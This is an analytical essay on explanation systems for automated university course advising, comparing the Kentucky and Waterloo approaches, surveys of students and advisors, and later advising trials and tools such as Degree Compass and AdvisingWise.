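Dodson and colleagues suggested adding "nearly certain" (above 0.95) and "nearly impossible" (below 0.05) to the scale of probability words. A student reads "likely" for both a 51% and a 79% chance, but "unlikely" for 49%. Given how often the team's grade predictions were wrong, a difference of two percentage points shouldn't matter much.

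For comparisons with past students, the program uses only "more likely" and "less likely", however small the difference. It describes an advantage of 19 percentage points, as in the table, in the same words as an advantage of one point.

Dodson and colleagues kept the same overall design in their 2013 article. According to Mattei and colleagues, that version added a sentence about how long it takes to reach a goal, because surveyed students had asked about it. The student names the goal, such as graduating or passing a particular final course, and the program estimates the time from past cases. In the published example, the student reads that past students took Software Engineering and went on to pass Algorithm Design and Analysis within four semesters.

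This is the only part of the explanation that gives her a timescale, but it leaves out how many students met it. The sentence would be true even if only two students in a hundred had passed within four semesters and the rest had taken longer or given up. It also doesn't compare Software Engineering with any other course she could take first.

### Waterloo's minimal sufficient explanations

A program could often fill in Khan, Poupart and Black's earlier templates for a bad action as well as for the best one. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009), they therefore looked for the smallest set of facts that proves the recommended action optimal, since no such set exists for an action that isn't optimal.

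Their model recommends two electives for each of a student's last three terms. She must pass six electives and cover three subject areas, and the model rewards her for meeting each requirement. The probabilities came from the records of about 14,000 undergraduates at Waterloo. The method has four steps:

1. For each result that affects the reward, calculate how often the student can expect to reach it if she takes the recommended courses and then follows the policy. This is its occupancy frequency. In the course model, where the rewards come only at the end and are not discounted, it is simply a probability.
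2. Multiply each frequency by the reward. The resulting terms add up to the value of the recommendation.
3. Rank the terms by how much each would lose if its reward fell to the lowest possible level.
4. Include terms from the top of the ranking, counting all the others at their lowest level, until the total exceeds the value of the second-best action.

Poupart took this work to Kentucky in February 2010. The slides of his talk, Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), in *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, include a worked example in which each requirement is worth 100 points:

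| | Chance of passing six courses | Chance of covering three areas | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended courses | 67% | 95% | 162 |
| Second-best courses | 25% | 68% | 93 |

The term for covering three areas is worth 95 points, which is more than 93 even if the student gets nothing for the other requirement, so this one fact is enough. The term for passing six courses is worth only 67 and would not be enough alone.

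In tests from 182 starting points, the explanation needed only one of a possible four terms in 134 cases and two in the other 48. It tended to need more terms when the best two actions were closer in value. The second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81% when two were needed.

The proof holds only within the model. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that the method cannot show whether the model's probabilities and rewards are correct. The Kentucky program has the same limitation.

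The student reads one of three templates, filled in with a frequency, rather than the proof. In the 2009 sample, she reads that taking two named courses is likely to lead to "CoursesCompleted = 6" about "0.86 times", as high as for any other action. For a study with students, the researchers made the wording plainer, for example a "79% chance" of completing six electives by the end of the final term. The student never sees the rewards or the value of the second-best choice, so she cannot check that the facts are sufficient.

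The templates can also hide how good the recommendation is. The program calls a frequency higher than for any other action only if it is at least twice the next highest. In Poupart's example, assuming no other choice gives the student more than a 68% chance of covering the three areas, she would read that her 95% chance is "as high as any other action", which makes the strongest fact in favour of the recommendation sound like a tie. Khan and colleagues later let students ask why the program had not recommended a course they preferred, and answered by filling in the same templates for that course. The student could then compare the two sets of numbers.

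Waterloo's method handles the choice between the broad and the general course because it calculates frequencies for a student who keeps following the policy. After the broad course she is certain to reach a result worth 10 points, and after the general course she can get only 6. One sentence would be enough to prove the recommendation, but it wouldn't tell her to wait for her result in the broad course before choosing between theory and programming.

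## Why students were meant to trust the advice, and what they said

Dodson and colleagues kept the mathematics out of the student's paragraph because they doubted that a proof of optimality would persuade most students to take a course. They based this partly on psychology and partly, they acknowledged, on intuition. The team later showed sample advice to nearly 200 students and ten advisors. Most students were willing to use such a tool, but most advisors were not.

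### The case for familiar, near-term reasons

The argument in the 2011 paper runs roughly as follows:

1. People often ignore a computer's advice, and distrust and misunderstanding are two of the reasons they give most often.
2. People reason badly with probabilities. Dodson and colleagues also suspected that the idea of a preordained chance of failure makes the average person uncomfortable.
3. People give too much weight to the near future, so they undervalue a course whose benefits come years later.
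4. The program should therefore offer reasons that are true, use the student's own vocabulary, and concern the next few courses instead of the whole degree.

The third step relies on a difference in how planners and people discount delayed rewards. The planner uses the same discount factor, 0.9, at every step. People tend towards hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A common formula divides the reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience.

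Suppose k is 1, with delay counted in semesters, and a student must choose between an easy course worth 10 points and a harder one worth 15 points a semester later. Six semesters before the easy course, it is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and the harder one is worth 15/8, or about 1.9, so she plans to take the harder one. When the time comes, the easy course is worth 10 and the harder one only 7.5, so she switches to the easy course, while the planner ranks the harder course higher at both times.

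Dodson and colleagues hoped to close this gap by describing a long-term plan through its short-term gains, which the program finds with its two-course comparisons (AFDVs). They expected other parts of the paragraph to build trust too. The opening sentence mentions that the program examined future courses, because users like to see the logic behind a recommendation. The evidence from past students resembles advisors' practice of sending a student to talk to someone who has taken the course.

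Students are sometimes right to distrust the advice, although the argument assumes they should follow it. A student who ignores the recommendation for the computer science minor because the model has no information about her career plans understands the model well.

### Arguments instead of explanations

Dodson and colleagues called their program an explanation system but described its output as arguments, following a distinction in Moore and Parker's textbook *Critical Thinking*. In an explanation, both people accept that something is true and discuss why. An advisor can explain why Discrete Mathematics is a good choice to a student who already agrees that she should take it next, but has to argue for it if she doesn't. The team was convinced that the recommended course was optimal but could not assume that the student agreed.

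The team therefore wanted the program to select the "most convincing" true statements. They contrasted this with Waterloo's minimal sufficient explanations, which are designed for "most coverage", meaning that they account for enough of the expected reward. Dodson and colleagues accepted that coverage was mathematically grounded and would convince people who understand probabilistic planning, but they suspected it would be less convincing to the average person.

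Berman (2024) also hypothesizes that people get more out of working with an AI system when it can engage in argument, and that explainability is not necessarily crucial in itself. He has a dialogue in mind, though, whereas the Kentucky paragraph presents one side, and a student who objects that she hates group projects gets no answer.

### True statements and warranted trust

Dodson and colleagues wrote that the text uses the near future to explain actions that "may only be preferable because of far future consequences". A student may therefore read a short-term reason for taking a course that is the best choice for a long-term one.

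Suppose Calculus II is worth taking now mainly because it will help with Algorithm Design and Analysis in three semesters, though it will also help a little with Discrete Mathematics next semester. The explanation the student reads mentions only Discrete Mathematics. She later decides to drop the minor before the algorithms course, but the reason she read still holds, so she takes a demanding course for a small benefit. If she had read the main reason, she would have known that the advice no longer applied.

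The team replies that the program chooses statements that are convincing "while still factual". That answers a charge of lying, but a selection of true statements can still mislead. A student's trust is warranted when it depends on how good the advice is, and the program's paragraph does little to help the student judge that. It can read the same whether the recommended course beat the alternatives narrowly or easily, and it omits unfavourable past results and the uncertainty of the grade predictions.

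The approach is defensible. Human advisors also choose which reasons to give, and a student who gives too much weight to the near future may need a near-term reason to do something she will later be glad she did. This defence works when the student shares the goals set for the planner, but the model of the minor rewarded only grades.

The team's plans for wording its advice are harder to defend. In 2011 it intended to test positive and negative framings of the same advice, hoping to make the recommendations more convincing. Three years later, Mattei and colleagues listed framing among the biases that an automated explanation could help people overcome, but a program that picks whichever framing gets more people to agree exploits that bias.

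Students may not correct for weak advice on their own. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that people combining their own judgement with an algorithm's relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. A student usually knows more than the Kentucky planner about her interests and workload, so on those matters she is more likely to rely on it too much than too little.

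### What the Kentucky students said

Mattei and colleagues report two anonymous surveys. For the first, they questioned about 326 students in an introductory programming course on what they wanted from advising. This was during the 2009–2010 academic year, before the explanation program existed. The students were strongly focused on their careers, and whether a course was required mattered far more to them than anything else.

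The second survey, in 2011–2012, covered 65 students in introductory computer science courses and 130 in introductory psychology courses. In a paper questionnaire, they read about two fictional students halfway through a minor, one with a grade average of about 3.5 out of 4 and one with 2.3, and judged the program's advice for each. Most respondents had grades close to those of the stronger fictional student, so most of the people judging the weaker student's advice were not struggling themselves.

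| | Computer science group | Psychology group |
|---|---|---|
| Considers how past students in the same situation did | 38 of 62 (61%) | 65 of 130 (50%) |
| Would use the tool at home | 31 of 44 (70%) | 95 of 121 (78%) |
| Would use it while talking to an advisor | 14 of 44 (32%) | 64 of 121 (53%) |
| Would often or always use it as part of the university's requirement checker | 24 of 44 (55%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |
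| Would use it instead of an advisor | 7 of 44 (16%) | 27 of 165 (16%), as printed |

The last figure cannot be right, because the psychology group had only 130 students. Most likely, 165 is the total for both groups, since 44 and 121 add up to 165. In that case, 20 of 121 psychology students, or 17%, would have replaced their advisor. If the 27 were all psychology students, the share would be 22%. Mattei and colleagues print the same count in both versions of the paper.

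Many of the students who did not want the tool worried that it ignored some of their preferences. The more technical ones asked how the team had built the model and doubted that it could capture what they wanted. More than half of those who answered the relevant questions mentioned factors that the minor's model leaves out, such as the number of projects, the professor, and whether two courses would make a semester hard if taken together. When students ranked nine influences on their choice of courses, "required by my major" came first, time of day second, and a suggestion from their advisor sixth.

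About three-quarters of the computer science group and 80% of the psychology group cared about past students' results, preparation for later courses, or both, which are the two kinds of reason the program gives. The team saw this as validating its method, but it doesn't show that a particular paragraph would persuade students or that persuading them would lead to better course choices. The 2014 paper reports no control group that saw the recommendation without the reasons, and no measure of whether anyone followed the advice. The students were judging advice for fictional people and had no decision to make.

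In 2011 the team promised to compare its "most convincing" paragraphs with "most coverage" ones. Mattei and colleagues do not report that comparison, and refer readers to the earlier papers for additional results. The abstract of the 2013 article by Dodson and colleagues describes the system and the aim of building trust, but mentions no comparison.

Fewer than 8% of the computer science group, and nobody in the psychology group, asked for more numbers and statistics. This fits the team's decision to replace probabilities with words, though the students had not seen a numerical version for comparison. About half of the psychology group and 40% of the computer science group wanted to try "what if" scenarios, such as rearranging the proposed courses or comparing times to graduation, which would let them test the recommendations themselves.

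### What the Kentucky advisors said

The ten advisors included computer science professors and staff from two colleges. They gave the advice a median of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 out of 5 for clarity. They rated the advice for the struggling student lower on both because the program could not address whether she should change her major. That may be the most important question for a student with a 2.3 average, but the planner only compares courses within the minor.

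Seven of the ten advisors said they would rarely or never use the system or recommend it to students. The other three would give students access only if they still had to meet an advisor. One objection was that two people who have to talk to each other don't need a computer in the middle. The advisors also feared that students would skip the meeting. Mattei and colleagues replied that the student survey did not support this fear. However, roughly one student in six had said in the survey that they would use the system instead of an advisor.

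Seven advisors rated evidence from past students the least important part of advising, but at least half of each student group took it into account. Mattei and colleagues conjectured that advisors think comparisons with past students play down a student's individuality, or discourage a student who can't match earlier results.

Some advisors gave radically different advice for the same fictional student, so they were not a consistent standard for judging the program. Mattei and colleagues suggested that better data on past students could also help advisors.

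### Waterloo's study of 37 students

Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring persuasion. They showed 37 computer science students at Waterloo five recommendations each, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from advisors. This produced 111 judgements of the program's explanations. In 59% of them the student understood the explanation without further information, and in 71% the student said it had added something that helped with the decision.

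Students at first disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases. After reading the explanation, they changed their minds in nine of the 26, or 35%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 54%. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because that range assumes the cases were independent, and each student judged three. Most of the remaining disagreements were about something the model left out, such as the student's interests, so a better explanation could not have resolved them.

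The nine reversals show that an explanation can change a student's mind, but not that the change was for the better. Khan and colleagues did not report whether any student went from agreeing to disagreeing. They also did not give any group a persuasive explanation of a poor recommendation, which would have shown whether students could tell a good recommendation from a poor one.

The Waterloo students were more curious about the calculations than the Kentucky students. Most of those who wanted more information asked for the figures for other courses or asked how the researchers had calculated the probabilities. A few wanted to know the sample size. The Waterloo students were all from computer science, and the program had already shown them percentages. Unlike "more likely", a statement such as "You have a 79% chance" prompts students to compare the alternatives.

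Few students favored the program's explanations alone. When asked what was most convincing, 57% chose having both the program's and the advisor's explanations, 32% chose only the advisor's, and 11% chose only the program's. For trustworthiness, the shares were 46%, 38% and 16%. Most students (65%) found the advisors' explanations easier to understand. If the system were online, 89% said they would use it before meeting an advisor and 70% said they would use it afterwards.

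Waterloo's advisors seem to have been more receptive than Kentucky's. They thought the explanations would help weak students focus on requirements they might miss, and saw the model's probabilities as a way to check their own beliefs about which courses were hard. They too doubted that an online system could replace them.

### Supporting advisors or replacing them

Mattei and colleagues concluded that software can support advisors but "cannot and should not replace in-person advising". Their surveys are good evidence that most students and advisors would not want a replacement, but weak evidence that a replacement would give worse results, because nobody compared students who had only the software with students who had only an advisor.

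A trial at Georgia State University in the United States tested a combination of the two. Researchers randomly assigned 1,037 first-year students either to ordinary advising or to specially trained advisors, who regularly reviewed degree plans and received computer-generated warnings about students at risk. Schechtman and colleagues report that after four years the second group had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned about six more credits. After six years its graduation rate was 7% higher.

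Eleven universities took part in the trial. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the early gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded by the end of the fourth year. Ithaka S+R also report that ten of the universities ended the programme after three years and only Georgia State continued it through the sixth. Because the trial changed the advisors, procedures and software together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

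Schechtman and colleagues examined records of advising meetings to find what the advisors contributed. One student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, and an advisor found classes in nearby buildings that also matched the student's interests. A grade predictor would not have had information about the condition. To look for such knowledge statistically, the researchers paired students with similar records at enrolment and randomly swapped the advisors' actions within pairs. If the real actions predicted later results better than the swapped ones, the advisors might have been acting on information missing from the records.

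Five of 20 kinds of action passed this test. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions the advisors took, so Schechtman and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the actions were potentially "expertly targeted". That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every action of a kind that passed, and a student who asks for help with next semester's schedule was likely to return anyway. The pairing also used only information from enrolment, such as high-school grades and test scores. An advisor could therefore pass the test by reacting to a bad first semester, but the Kentucky planner would have known the first-semester grades too. The advisors' written notes are better evidence, because they mention money problems and personal circumstances that neither system would have known about.

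*AdvisingWise* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to draft answers to questions from computer science master's students at a private US university. An advisor must approve or edit every draft before the student sees it. Each draft lists its sources, and a note visible only to the advisor identifies missing information. The sources and note give the advisor some indication of when to trust the answer less, which the Kentucky paragraph lacks.

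An expert rated 16 of 19 answers as highly accurate. Eight advisors then tried the system on four sample questions. Beforehand, most were neutral or sceptical about AI in advising, and one warned that even a 1% error rate would make such a tool useless because correcting the errors would take too long. Afterwards, five of the eight rated the system 4 out of 5 for usefulness, and four said their concerns had eased.

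These advisors were more welcoming than Kentucky's, but they were judging an easier task. Most of the sample questions were about rules, such as whether work placements earn credit, and the advisors kept control of every answer. No students took part in the advisors' trial. The system ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Newer models have far surpassed both, so the system's accuracy is a poor guide to what current software could do.

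Austin Peay State University introduced the course recommender Degree Compass in 2011, and students used it for years. According to Johnson (2018), in *Are You Still There?*, it correctly predicted nearly 90% of the time whether a student would pass a course. Graduation rates rose in its early years, but the university was also running about 20 other programmes to help students, and Loretta Griffy, the official in charge of the tool, told Johnson that nobody could attribute the rise to any one programme. By 2018 the university no longer tracked how many students used Degree Compass. Griffy said that first-year students preferred printed planning charts to almost anything else.

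The education software company D2L bought Degree Compass in 2013, and by 2018 its version did not show students their predicted grades. The company wanted to avoid discouraging them or creating self-fulfilling prophecies. A similar worry had led the Kentucky team to withhold predictions in 2002. But a student who can't see a forecast can't question a recommendation that depends on it. Giving the forecast to an advisor partly solves this, since the advisor can check it against what the student says and decide how to raise it. D2L had expected students to use the tool by themselves, but found that most interested colleges did not want students to deal with the recommendations on their own.
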